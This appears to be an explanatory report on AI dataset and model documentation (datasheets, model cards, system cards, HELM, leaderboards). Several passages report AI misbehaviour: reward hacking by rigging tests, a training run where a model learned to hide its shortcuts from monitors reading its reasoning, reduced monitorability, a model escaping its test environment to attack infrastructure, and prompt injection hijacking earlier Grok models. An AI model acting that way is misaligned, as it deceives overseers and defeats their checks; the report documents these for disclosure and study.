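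To find the illegal links, LAION obtained about 16 million fingerprints from the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, and more from Thiel. It compared them with fingerprints of its own images, which it had computed in early 2023 for a different reason. Because the set consists of links, an attacker who gains control of a web page can swap the picture and so tamper with other people's training data, and fingerprints expose the swap. (A datasheet wouldn't necessarily raise this problem; *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) notes that its maintenance questions don't deal specifically with security.)

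LAION found 2,236 matching links, including Thiel's 1,008. The three sources' matches add up to 2,861, so some images were presumably on more than one list. LAION called 2,236 an upper bound and said it refuted claims of many thousands. But it is an upper bound only for images the organisations already knew about, and it depends on exact fingerprints, which stop matching if someone resizes or crops the picture. LAION's figure is therefore compatible with Thiel's guess.

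LAION complained that it learned of the report from a Bloomberg journalist one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. The complaint seems fair, since the links stayed public in the meantime. But 404 Media found that someone had reported a suspicious caption on Hugging Face's website in August 2022, and that one of LAION-5B's engineers replied seven months later.

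### Would a better datasheet have helped?

Filling out a datasheet could not have revealed these images. LAION answered nearly all the questions, often at length, and could have answered every one truthfully without knowing the images were there. People could not have found them by looking either. Knowing Machines calculated that viewing each picture for one second would take 781 years of full-time work.

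LAION could have found many of the illegal images by using fingerprint lists that existed before it built the set. Thiel told Hendrix that LAION could have filtered out all the known material while assembling the data if it had consulted a child-safety organisation. A datasheet might have helped if it had included a question such as "Which lists of known illegal material did you check the data against?" LAION would have had to answer "none", and a conference reviewer might have noticed. LAION now recommends such checks to everyone who builds datasets from the web.

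Documentation in a wider sense did help Thiel find abuse material in the dataset. LAION had published a score for how likely each image was to be unsafe, and he used those scores to decide where to look. LAION's detector had rated most of the abuse material he found as more than 90% likely to be unsafe.

### Open sets and closed ones

Thiel said he could do the analysis only because LAION had been open about its data. He suspected that other companies' training sets had the same problem to varying degrees, but nobody outside those companies could check. By this reasoning, a scandal about an open dataset is weak evidence that open datasets are worse than closed ones. Such a scandal may even encourage developers to disclose less, and Thiel noted that newer versions of Stable Diffusion came with less information about their training.

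However, the set was public for about 21 months before anyone measured the problem, even though people in the field had been exchanging stories about it. Releasing the set openly also caused harm that a closed set would not have, because LAION was distributing working links to abuse images and could not recall the copies.

The owner of a closed set can also check it, using the same fingerprint lists and with better access to the original pictures. Some companies may well do this, but the public has to rely on what they say. Training data were among the subjects on which companies disclosed least in the 2025 transparency index.

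### The audit of dataset licences

LAION-5B had a single creator, but developers often fine-tune a model on hundreds of smaller datasets, many of which other people have already combined and repackaged, and information gets lost at each step. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), a team that included lawyers, tried to recover some of this information by tracing 44 popular collections containing 1,858 text datasets for fine-tuning. For each dataset, they looked for a licence that its creators had given to the data rather than to the accompanying code, and compared it with the licence label on three websites where developers find datasets.

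The label was missing for 72% of the datasets on GitHub, 70% on Papers with Code and 69% on Hugging Face. The team cut the missing share to about 30% by going back to the original papers and pages.

Their abstract also mentions error rates of more than 50%, but these include missing labels. On Hugging Face, about 65% of the labels disagreed with the team's findings, and roughly three-quarters of those were blank. Less often, the labels were wrong in a more serious way, allowing commercial use for 122 of the 432 datasets that the team classed as restricted to non-commercial or academic use. Some of those 432 classifications are debatable. The team counted text generated by OpenAI's models as non-commercial because OpenAI's terms forbid using it to build competitors, but those terms may not bind third parties. The audit also covered only public fine-tuning data, so it doesn't show how carefully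 large companies keep their private records.

Mahari and colleagues wrote software that compiles the sources, licences and languages of many datasets into one document, which they call a Data Provenance Card. Gebru and colleagues had rejected automation, but the two positions are easy to reconcile, because software can list who made each of several hundred datasets even though only the creators can explain why they chose their data.

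Mahari and colleagues reported that datasheets had become rarer, and blamed the size of modern datasets and the growing threat of copyright claims. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends that no organisation admit a training dataset to its registry without a datasheet.

### Why developers withhold the details

Developers face a real threat of copyright claims. By the end of 2023, a group of artists had sued Stability AI and Midjourney over Stable Diffusion, and Getty Images had sued Stability AI for allegedly copying more than 12 million pictures. LAION offered a tool that let people search the set for their own images, and a company that published a comparable list would be giving claimants evidence. This explains why a company's lawyers advise silence, but the public has little reason to accept it, because silence disadvantages the people whose work the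 company used. Silence can also create a legal problem, because most of the licences in the audit required users to credit the source. Mahari and colleagues observed that some leading developers credited nobody.

Privacy is a better reason for not publishing the data themselves. During LAION's clean-up, Human Rights Watch reported 399 links to pictures that might reveal private information about children. LAION could confirm only some of them but removed every link that matched. Bender and Friedman recognised that even a description can identify people if it concerns a small group, and suggested giving ranges instead of exact figures and asking for permission. A developer can still say which kinds of sources it used, how it filtered them and whether anyone consented.

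Gebru and colleagues conceded that a datasheet might give away trade secrets. A rival could learn a lot from exactly how a developer mixes and filters its data, and some of those details may deserve protection. But a developer can keep them secret and still say that it is withholding something. People in Pushkarna and colleagues' studies wanted to know whether a gap in a data card meant that the information was secret or that nobody had it, since a company with careful private records can fix a fault much more easily than one with none. The European Union and California now require developers to publish summaries of their training data, and much of the argument is therefore about how detailed a summary has to be.

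A summary would not have revealed the images in LAION-5B either. Thiel wanted closed training sets to be open to public audit, but a company wouldn't need to publish its data to address this problem. LAION removed 2,236 links by comparing fingerprints, without opening any pictures. A child-protection organisation could run the same comparison on a company's private data and publish the number of matches. The public would have to trust the company to hand over the whole set, but not to report the result.

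## Documenting the model: from model cards to system cards

A datasheet describes what goes into a model. The furniture shop also needs to know how well the finished model works and whose e-mails it works well on. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers provide this information in a model card, a one- or two-page document that comes with each model. The nine researchers, most of whom worked at Google, included Gebru, and they intended the model card as a companion to the datasheet.

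Model cards were a response to a pattern in which faults came to light only after release, when the people affected spoke up. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that commercial face-recognition systems could not detect her face. She and her colleagues then showed that such systems made far more errors on some groups, including darker-skinned women. The documentation for commercial models, where it existed, contained very little about such failures.

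A model card has nine sections. Mitchell and colleagues filled in a sample card for a small model that detects smiles in photographs.

| Section | The smile detector's card |
|---|---|
| Model details | A neural network by researchers at Google and the University of Toronto, version 1, 2018 |
| Intended use | Fun applications, such as drawing cartoon smiles on photographs; not for detecting emotions |
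| Factors | Gender and age; skin type, camera and lighting probably matter too, but the public data lack labels for them |
| Metrics | Four error rates, covering both missed smiles and false alarms |
| Evaluation data | The test portion of CelebA, a public set of celebrity photographs |
| Training data | The training portion of the same set |
| Quantitative analyses | Error rates by gender, by age, and by the two combined |
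| Ethical considerations | The faces belong to public figures |
| Caveats and recommendations | Only two gender classes, and no results by race or skin type |

A model card works well for a model with one task. A foundation model may sort e-mails, write code and answer medical questions, and each task would need its own results. Mitchell and colleagues let developers define the intended use as broadly as they liked, so the intended-use section is easy to fill in but not very informative for a general model.

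### Results broken down by group

Their central demand was that developers report results separately for different groups of people. Suppose the shop tests its e-mail sorter on 1,000 e-mails, 900 from native English speakers and 100 from customers writing in a second language. The model sorts 96% of the first group's e-mails correctly and 76% of the second group's. The overall accuracy is the average of the two, weighted by the size of each group:

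(900 × 96% + 100 × 76%) ÷ 1,000 = (864 + 76) ÷ 1,000 = 94%

A supplier can truthfully advertise 94% accuracy even though the model gets 24% of the second group's e-mails wrong and only 4% of the first group's, so second-language customers face six times the error rate. Reporting only the overall figure also gives the supplier little reason to fix this. Raising the smaller group's accuracy from 76% to 96% would add two points to the overall score, but so would raising the majority's by just over two points.

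Mitchell and colleagues also wanted results for combinations of groups, such as older women. They cited a failed lawsuit from 1976, in which Emma DeGraffenreid accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges reasoned that the company hired plenty of women as secretaries and plenty of Black people for factory work. But the secretaries were all white, and the Black factory workers were all men. Testing a model by sex and age separately can miss the same kind of problem. If a model is right 80% of the time for older women and younger men, and 100% for younger women and older men, it scores 90% for women, men, older people and younger people when the groups are equal in size.

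The combinations did matter in the smile detector's results. When the model labelled a photograph of an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. It also missed more real smiles among men as a whole. How much each kind of error matters depends on the use. An app that picks out cheerful holiday photographs can tolerate some false alarms. In surveillance, false alarms matter to the people being watched, although those watching may care most about misses.

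The second sample card covered Perspective, a tool that scores online comments for toxicity. Its first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and its fifth version did much better. The testers had to write artificial sentences that differed only in the identity term, because real comments about some groups are disproportionately abusive. Bender and colleagues later criticised such software for the same bias, so the card's format could expose a real problem.

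Breaking results down by group makes them less certain, because each group is smaller than the whole. With 100 e-mails, the 76% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. If only ten of them came from older customers, the margin for that subgroup would be about 26 points, making the result nearly useless. Mitchell and colleagues asked for such margins on every figure, but only a much bigger test would narrow them enough. Testers also need to know people's race, gender or age, which is sensitive information. The researchers preferred labels that people had chosen for themselves, and wanted developers to state when somebody else had guessed.

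Mitchell and colleagues also left developers some large exemptions. A card could omit most details about training data if these were proprietary, and nobody would check the rest. They wrote that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)", and they doubted that anyone could standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones. They saw outside audits as a necessary addition.

### What developers put in their cards

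Hugging Face, one of the main websites where developers share models, adopted the model card format and published guidelines for it. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed all 74,970 models on the site as of October 2022. Only 32,111 of them (about 43%) had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used keyword-searching software to determine which sections each card contained.

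| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly wrote about how they had trained the model, which they already knew. They were much less likely to report tests or limitations, which take extra work and may put people off. Even among the most popular models, fewer than half had an evaluation section. Those sections tended to give one figure for the whole test set, the practice that Mitchell and colleagues had proposed model cards to correct.

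Only 639 cards mentioned environmental impact, and in 542 of them a model-building tool had inserted the text automatically. Every section except training and environmental impact was becoming less common over time. Automation seems to have been almost the only thing that got developers to report quantities that software can measure, such as carbon emissions, although Gebru and colleagues had opposed automatic datasheets.

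The figures are four years old, and keyword counts don't measure quality. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports a newer check of 100 cards from the same site. More than 90% covered evaluation metrics and computing, about 60% covered uses for which the model is unsuitable, and only about 20% covered interpretability, meaning how far anyone can explain the model's outputs. The sample is small and was scored differently, so the two studies can't show how much practice has improved. In both studies, the cards' technical descriptions were more complete than their warnings.

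Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment to find out whether a good card makes people more likely to download a model. A Hugging Face employee, who was one of the researchers, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each took about 40 minutes. The team added 26 cards in one week of November 2022 and 16 in the next, and compared average weekly downloads for three weeks before and after. They also tracked 92 similar models that they left alone, so that they could subtract any change that affected everybody:

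effect of the card = change in downloads for models given cards − change for models left alone

In the first and larger batch, downloads rose by 2.2% for models with new cards and 2.4% for the others, so the cards had no visible effect. In the second batch, downloads rose by 29.0% for models with new cards (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%) and didn't change significantly for the others. Liang and colleagues suggested that the Thanksgiving holiday had muted the first result. This explanation isn't very convincing, because the holiday, on 24 November, fell within three weeks of both batches and affected the comparison models as well.

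Cards may increase downloads, but somebody should repeat the experiment with more models. Downloads are also an odd measure of success for a document partly meant to stop people from using the wrong model. If the furniture shop chose something else because of what it read in a card, the card would have served its purpose, even though the missing download would count as a failure in the experiment.

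### From model to system

The filters, hidden instructions and monitoring that surround a model in a product can greatly change its behaviour. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with the argument that documentation should cover this whole system, because the risk depends on how data, model and product fit together. Such a document is usually called a system card, although companies use the names "model card" and "system card" loosely.

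xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), for example, is partly about a system. xAI had written standing instructions, known as a system prompt, to counter many of the undesirable behaviours it tested for, and it judged the overall risk to be low "with these mitigations". A business that used the model with different instructions could not assume that the same judgement applied. Anthropic goes further and sells one model as two products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, covers both. Fable has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A card about the model alone could not distinguish them.

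The reports also grew because companies began to test for severe risks. In November 2025, Google published a separate document, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), on weapons, hacking, the automation of AI research and harmful manipulation, with some early work on models that act against their developers' intentions. A reader learns less about training data from Google's Gemini 2.5 cards than from LAION's datasheet. The card for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, updated in May 2025, describes the data as "a large-scale, diverse collection" of web documents, code, images, audio and video. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* uses almost the same wording on how Google filtered its data, including the assurance that safety filtering was in line with the company's commitment to responsible AI.

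By 2026 the largest companies were publishing documents that have little in common with the original one or two pages.

| Model | Form and length | An admission or correction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | A 319-page system card | Several figures named the wrong one of the two models |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | A system card on the web, with a separate short overview | The model is harder to monitor than its predecessor |
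| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | A safety and security report of more than 92 pages | A penalty in training taught a model to hide its shortcuts |

The page count for Claude comes from Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive entry for the card. Anthropic published the *System Card* (2026) for these models at launch on 9 June and added a dated list of corrections two days later. One corrected the setting at which Fable 5 had performed best on a test called Vending-Bench. A document of this size is likely to contain errors, and listing them publicly is good practice. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said that the level of misaligned behaviour was low and similar to that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8, and referred readers to a numbered section of the card for details.

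Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has 34 pages on misuse, eight on safeguards against misuse, and at least about 30 on loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Its sections on weapons, hacking and manipulation each include testing by outsiders. Most of this material is organized by type of threat rather than by group of users. It covers the damage a model could do when it works, whereas Mitchell and colleagues mainly wanted to know which people a model fails. Both matter, but a reader can't infer one from the other, because a model that is useless to a terrorist may still misread a complaint from a customer writing in a second language.

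OpenAI disclosed in its system card that GPT-6 Astra's "monitorability" had decreased compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, which means that misbehaviour is harder to detect by observing the model at work. In the shorter overview, OpenAI also reported that, in a simulation on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Fewer flags could mean that Astra misbehaves less, but some of the drop might come from monitors missing more. Someone who saw only the flag comparison would probably be too reassured by it.

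Mitchell and colleagues' intended readers for model cards included the people affected by a model, policymakers and programmers, but hardly any of them will read 319 pages. OpenAI's short overview is a sensible response, although it lets the company decide which findings most people see.

### A disclosure that no template asked for

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of problems such as reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score in training through a shortcut, for instance by rigging a program to pass its tests instead of making it work. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes what happened when Google accidentally applied a penalty for such shortcuts to the written reasoning as well.

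Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the relevant passage of Google's full report. To estimate the effect of the penalty, Google's researchers examined a small training run that was not part of any released model. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that usually indicate hacking became 26% more common. The model took 11.2% of its shortcuts without mentioning them at the start, and 36.4% by the end. If the 26% is a fair measure of how much hacking increased, silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

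In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts at about the same rate, so the penalty probably caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run. This is one small run, and the exact numbers may not carry over to other models. Still, the result matters to developers who rely on reading their models' reasoning, because this kind of pressure can make the reasoning look cleaner while the behaviour gets worse.

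None of the nine sections of a model card would have prompted Google to report this. A template covers only the problems its designers thought of, and in 2018 nobody was worrying about penalties on a model's written reasoning. A long, free-form report has room for unexpected findings, but readers can easily miss them. This one was in a short subsection more than 90 pages in.

The same freedom allows a company to leave information out. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) concedes that developers may disclose selectively, and warns of "safetywashing", in which a company publishes safety information that looks impressive but does little for safety. The paper proposes making the card consistent with the model's licence and acceptable-use policy, and adding outside audits. Consistency checks would expose some contradictions,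 but only the audits would catch information omitted from all three documents.

### Late and missing reports

A report is most useful before people commit to a model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, and on 9 April Fortune (2025) reported that there was still no model card. Google had made promises to the contrary, including a commitment at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish its models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company had tested the model before release, which did not explain why the public couldn't see the results.

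In the card that followed, the one with the brief account of training data, Google explained that it publishes a full technical report once for each family of models, after the model becomes generally available. Google had published the full report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), by July. Under this policy, a company can let the public use a model for months as a "preview" without having to publish the complete results. The label may accurately describe how finished the product is, but it does not help a person whom the preview misleads.

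xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and its model card bears the date 20 August. In that card, xAI also acknowledged that earlier generations of Grok had been willing to help with serious crimes and that attackers could hijack them by planting instructions in the text they processed. Businesses that had built products on those earlier models would have wanted to know this while they were still using them.

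A report published after a model's announcement is not necessarily late. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on 30 September as "rolling out soon", and Google's safety post followed 13 days later. For the furniture shop, the report is late if the shop could use the model before the report was available.

The largest count of missing results covers Chinese models. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Reuters reported the findings on 9 October, and China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises them. Only 31 releases had a published safety result that SemiAnalysis could match to the specific model, and nine of these, or 1.1% of all releases, had one by launch. SemiAnalysis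 found no safety disclosure for 813 releases.

The companies may have run tests privately. The count also gives a minor variant from 2021 the same weight as a flagship model from 2026, so it probably understates how much the companies disclose about the models that matter most. And without the same count for American companies, it can't show how much the two countries differ. Even so, 813 out of 857 is hard to dismiss, particularly as the best downloadable models are now Chinese. People who run a downloaded model on their own computers need the documentation more, because no company is monitoring the model for them.

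There are some signs of change. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that DeepSeek has published a policy for assessing and limiting the risks of its most advanced models. MiniMax, another of the nine companies, disclosed that its new model M4 could escape from a test environment and attack the company's infrastructure, and it restricted some of the model's abilities in the public version.

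## Testing many models on many criteria: Stanford's HELM

A company that publishes test results usually picks the tests itself, so the furniture shop may find two thorough model reports that have no test in common. In 2022 this was normal. When Google introduced its model T5 and Anthropic introduced an early model of its own, they did not use a single dataset in common. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, proposed that every major model should face the same tasks, under the same conditions, and that testers should measure more than accuracy. They called the project HELM and ran it from Stanford's CRFM. (Its lead author, Percy Liang, is not the Liang who led the study of model cards on Hugging Face.)

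### What HELM tested

HELM's basic unit is the scenario, which combines a task, a type of text and a language, such as summarizing news articles in English. Earlier benchmarks were mostly collections of existing datasets, which made it hard to see what they left out. Liang and colleagues first listed the scenarios that matter and then chose the ones they could feasibly test, so that the gaps would be visible. The biggest gap was that every core scenario was in English.

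HELM tested models on 16 core scenarios covering six kinds of task: answering questions, searching, summarizing, judging sentiment, detecting toxic comments and classifying other text. Another 26 scenarios tested particular skills and risks, such as reasoning, repeating copyrighted text and writing disinformation. HELM used seven kinds of metric on the core scenarios.

| Metric | What it measures |
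|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often the model is right |
| Calibration | Whether the model's confidence is justified, so that it gets about 90% of answers right when it is 90% sure |
| Robustness | Accuracy when the text contains typos and other small changes |
| Fairness | Accuracy when, for example, the text is in a different dialect |
| Bias | Whether the model's text favours some groups, for instance by mentioning men more than women |
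| Toxicity | How often the model writes abusive text |
| Efficiency | How much time and computing the model needs |

The shop would care about several of these. If its e-mail sorter is well calibrated, for example, staff can check only the e-mails it sorts with low confidence. Liang and colleagues measured 98 of the 112 possible pairs of core scenario and metric. Other benchmarks tended to test toxicity or bias on a separate dataset, if at all, which makes it hard to see whether a model gains accuracy while getting worse on another measure.

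To keep conditions equal, HELM gave every model the same instructions and the same five worked examples for each scenario, with no fine-tuning. It tested 30 models from 12 organisations, including three models that were closed to the public. Before HELM, the average model had results on 17.9% of the core scenarios, even counting later tests by other researchers. HELM raised this to 96.0%. The evaluation took 4,939 test runs, $38,001 in fees to companies and about 19,500 hours of processor time, which is much less than training a large model requires.

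### What the first round found

All 30 models are now obsolete, so the 2022 rankings are only of historical interest. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was the most accurate, winning more than 90% of its head-to-head comparisons. Anthropic's model came third, just behind a model from Microsoft and NVIDIA that was ten times its size. OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models to follow instructions, and Liang and colleagues concluded that this was an efficient way to improve a model.

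Accurate models were usually also robust and fair, with some alarming exceptions. The Microsoft and NVIDIA model's accuracy on questions about stories fell from 72.6% to 38.9% when the testers made small changes to the text. Meta's OPT did about as well as chance at detecting toxic comments, with 51.3% accuracy on comments mentioning Black people and 50.8% on those mentioning white people. After similar changes, its accuracy dropped to 8.8% and 24.3% respectively. Someone who looked only at the original figures would have thought it treated the two groups alike.

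On a test of social bias, the three most accurate models were the only ones whose guesses followed common prejudices when a question didn't give enough information to answer it.

HELM's testers found that a model's score could depend heavily on how they presented the questions, which makes HELM's own comparisons harder to trust. OPT scored 79.1% on a multiple-choice benchmark called HellaSwag when the testers presented each possible answer separately. When they listed the answers together, as in an ordinary exam, and included five worked examples, it scored 30.2%, which is close to guessing. The best format also differed between models, so giving every model the same prompt isn't necessarily fair. Liang and colleagues acknowledged this problem but didn't have a solution. A tester could instead look for the best prompt for each model, but then the scores would partly reflect how hard the tester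 had looked.

### The mean win rate

With so many scenarios, people want a single ranking. Liang and colleagues compared models by how often each one beat the others. For one scenario, the calculation is:

win rate = number of other models it beats ÷ number of other models

The mean win rate is the average of this over all scenarios. It works even when scenarios use different scales, but a model's result depends on which other models are in the comparison. The invented example below starts with only models A and B, then adds C and D.

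| Model | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Mean score | Mean win rate, A and B only | Mean win rate, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 | 60 | 80.0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| B | 80 | 80 | 70 | 76.7 | 1/3 | 7/9 |
| C | 70 | 70 | 66 | 68.7 | – | 4/9 |
| D | 60 | 60 | 64 | 61.3 | – | 1/9 |

Suppose model A beats model B on the first two of three scenarios and loses on the third, so A's mean win rate is 2/3 and B's is 1/3. Models C and D are then added. Both lose to A and B on the first two scenarios but score between them on the third. A now beats all three rivals on scenarios 1 and 2 and none on scenario 3, so its mean win rate is still (1 + 1 + 0) ÷ 3 = 2/3. B beats two of its three rivals on scenarios 1 and 2 and all three on scenario 3, so its mean win rate rises to (2/3 + 2/3 + 1) ÷ 3 = 7/9. B now ranks above A, although neither model's scores have changed.

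The win rate also doesn't reflect the size of a lead, so a lead of a tenth of a point counts as much as a lead of 40 points. A model's win rates from two dates aren't comparable if the list of models changed in between.

Averaging the scores themselves avoids these problems, and Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) ranks models by their mean scores. But a mean score only makes sense if all the scenarios use a similar scale, and scenarios on which the models' scores differ widely affect the ranking most.

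### HELM today

HELM grew from a paper into a free software toolkit with a set of leaderboards. The project page, Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, lists extensions to image generators, audio models and medical tasks, among others. CRFM publishes the prompts and the models' answers, and anyone can rerun the tests.

CRFM built *HELM Arabic*, one of the later leaderboards, in December 2025 with the company Arabic.AI, whose own model came first overall and on six of the seven benchmarks. That is an obvious conflict of interest, although outsiders can check the results because CRFM published all the models' answers. Equal conditions had also become harder to define. CRFM switched off the models' written reasoning where it could and left out models that always reason before answering, but a customer choosing a model would normally leave the reasoning on.

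HELM is no longer under active development. According to its *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have maintained it as time permits since 1 June 2026. They will fix serious bugs and may accept code for notable new models and tests, but they won't add features or put new results on the leaderboards, so the official rankings won't include any model released since then. Some tests may also stop working as companies change or withdraw the services those tests rely on.

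### Questions the model has already seen

HELM's questions are public, so developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes "cheating" models deliberately trained on the test questions from all ten scenarios in HELM Lite, a smaller version of HELM. Liang and colleagues admitted in 2022 that they had little idea how much of their test material the 30 models had already seen.

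This is train-test overlap, and it was easier to avoid when the person who designed a test also specified the training data. Now one organisation writes the test and another trains the model on much of the web. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman et al., 2024) describes three ways in which overlap arises. A developer's crawler may pick up a published test, or it may pick up the source the questions came from, such as Wikipedia. A company may also store the questions a tester sends to its model and later train on them.

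Contamination can have a large effect on scores. OpenAI reported strong results for GPT-4 on programming problems from the website Codeforces and said there was no contamination. Someone then found that it solved all ten of the pre-2021 problems they tried but none of the more recent ones.

Zhang and colleagues checked the leading models of 30 developers that had published results on public tests. A developer passed if it had released its training data, so that others could measure its overlap with the tests, or if it had published meaningful overlap figures and explained how it got them. Only nine passed. Four had released their data, and the other five, including OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, had published an analysis or described how they filtered out test questions. Google failed because it gave too little detail about its method, while Anthropic, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek had published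 no analysis for the models checked.

That was a low bar, since the researchers didn't judge whether the methods were any good. They also contacted the developers who failed at first, and three of the nine passed only after being contacted.

Measuring overlap is difficult even for a developer with all the data. The usual method is to look for identical runs of, say, ten words in the test and the training data. This misses translated or paraphrased questions. It also flags stock phrases, such as the standard opening of a programming exercise, that reveal nothing about the answer. Developers choose different lengths and thresholds, so one company's 5% overlap may not be comparable to another's. Zhang and colleagues tried to get developers to adopt a common procedure. Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest, but most developers had no incentive to take part.

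Testers can reduce the problem without the developer's help, but each method has a drawback. If they keep their questions secret, everyone else has to trust that the questions are sound. New questions cost money and stop being new once developers train the next model. Test designers can also add a "canary string", a unique code that lets developers find the test and remove it from their training data, but this only works if developers look for it. Zhang and colleagues' proposal, that anyone who publishes a score on a public test should also publish how much the model's training data overlaps with the test, seems the most reasonable because it places no burden on companies that don't want to advertise their scores.

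### Picking the best attempt

Chatbot Arena, a website that launched in 2023, lets visitors type in whatever they like instead of using a fixed set of questions. They see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores similar to chess ratings. On the usual chess scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 11 points about 52%.

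The site also let companies test unreleased models in private. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million votes and 243 models and found that Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. A company that tests many versions and publishes only the best score gets an inflated result, partly through luck, because the best of several noisy results is, on average, higher than a single result, even when all the versions are equally good.

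To see how large this effect can be, suppose ten models would each answer 80% of questions correctly in the long run, and each takes a separate test of 100 questions. Chance alone moves a typical score by about 4 points, and the best of the ten will on average score about 86%. The company could truthfully publish 86% for a model whose long-run accuracy is 80%.

To test this on the real site, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The gain from testing many versions was bigger in a simulation, but the paper reports its size inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

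LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation. It calculated that a company testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes would gain about 11 points, and that the gain would disappear as new votes came in. The two scores for the identical model were within the margin of error. LMArena also said that any company could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that it had helped Cohere, where several of the paper's authors work, to test nine models that year.

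LMArena is right about the simulation and the margin of error. But the overlap between the two scores doesn't refute the argument, because the margin of error is what makes choosing the best attempt worthwhile. New votes remove the luck over time, though probably not before the company has announced its ranking, and they don't remove the advantage of choosing the version that visitors like best. LMArena sees this as helping companies find their best model, which is true only if visitors' taste is a good guide to quality.

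Llama 4 itself is a reason for doubt, because the version that reached the top of the leaderboard was not the one Meta released. In a statement reproduced by the AI blogger Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the tested version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

Singh and colleagues also found that some companies got far more of the site's data than others. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared less than 30%. When the researchers trained a model with more of this data, its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the experiment shows little about the real site. The experiment still suggests that companies can train for this style of question.

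The paper called for a ban on withdrawing scores and a limit on private versions, perhaps three at a time. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) wanted each top score to have a footnote listing how many versions the company had tried and how the others scored. This would take little effort and let readers judge for themselves how much luck had contributed to the score.

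LMArena, now called Arena, promised to mark some scores as provisional if a company had tested more than ten versions at once. Its rules, updated in April 2026, require a company to confirm in writing that the model it tests before release is identical to the one it will release. The public must also be able to use the model within two weeks of the score appearing. These rules would have caught the Llama 4 switch, but readers still don't learn how many versions a company tried.

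Luck also inflates the top scores on leaderboards where nobody hides anything, because the model in first place is likely to have been lucky as well as good. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) proposed a correction that estimates how much of a score comes from this selection by repeatedly drawing smaller samples of the test questions and ranking the models again on each. The bias shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions.

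### Does the test measure what its name suggests?

A model's score can be misleading if the test doesn't measure what people think it does, even if the model has never seen the questions and had only one attempt. Psychologists call this a problem of construct validity. A test called "reasoning" has high construct validity if models that do well on it are good at reasoning.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how benchmark designers deal with this in *Measuring what Matters*. They searched 46,114 conference papers by keyword, screened the 2,189 matches with a language model, and had 29 experts read those that passed, which left 445 papers that introduced a benchmark. About 78% defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Just over half of the papers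 offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

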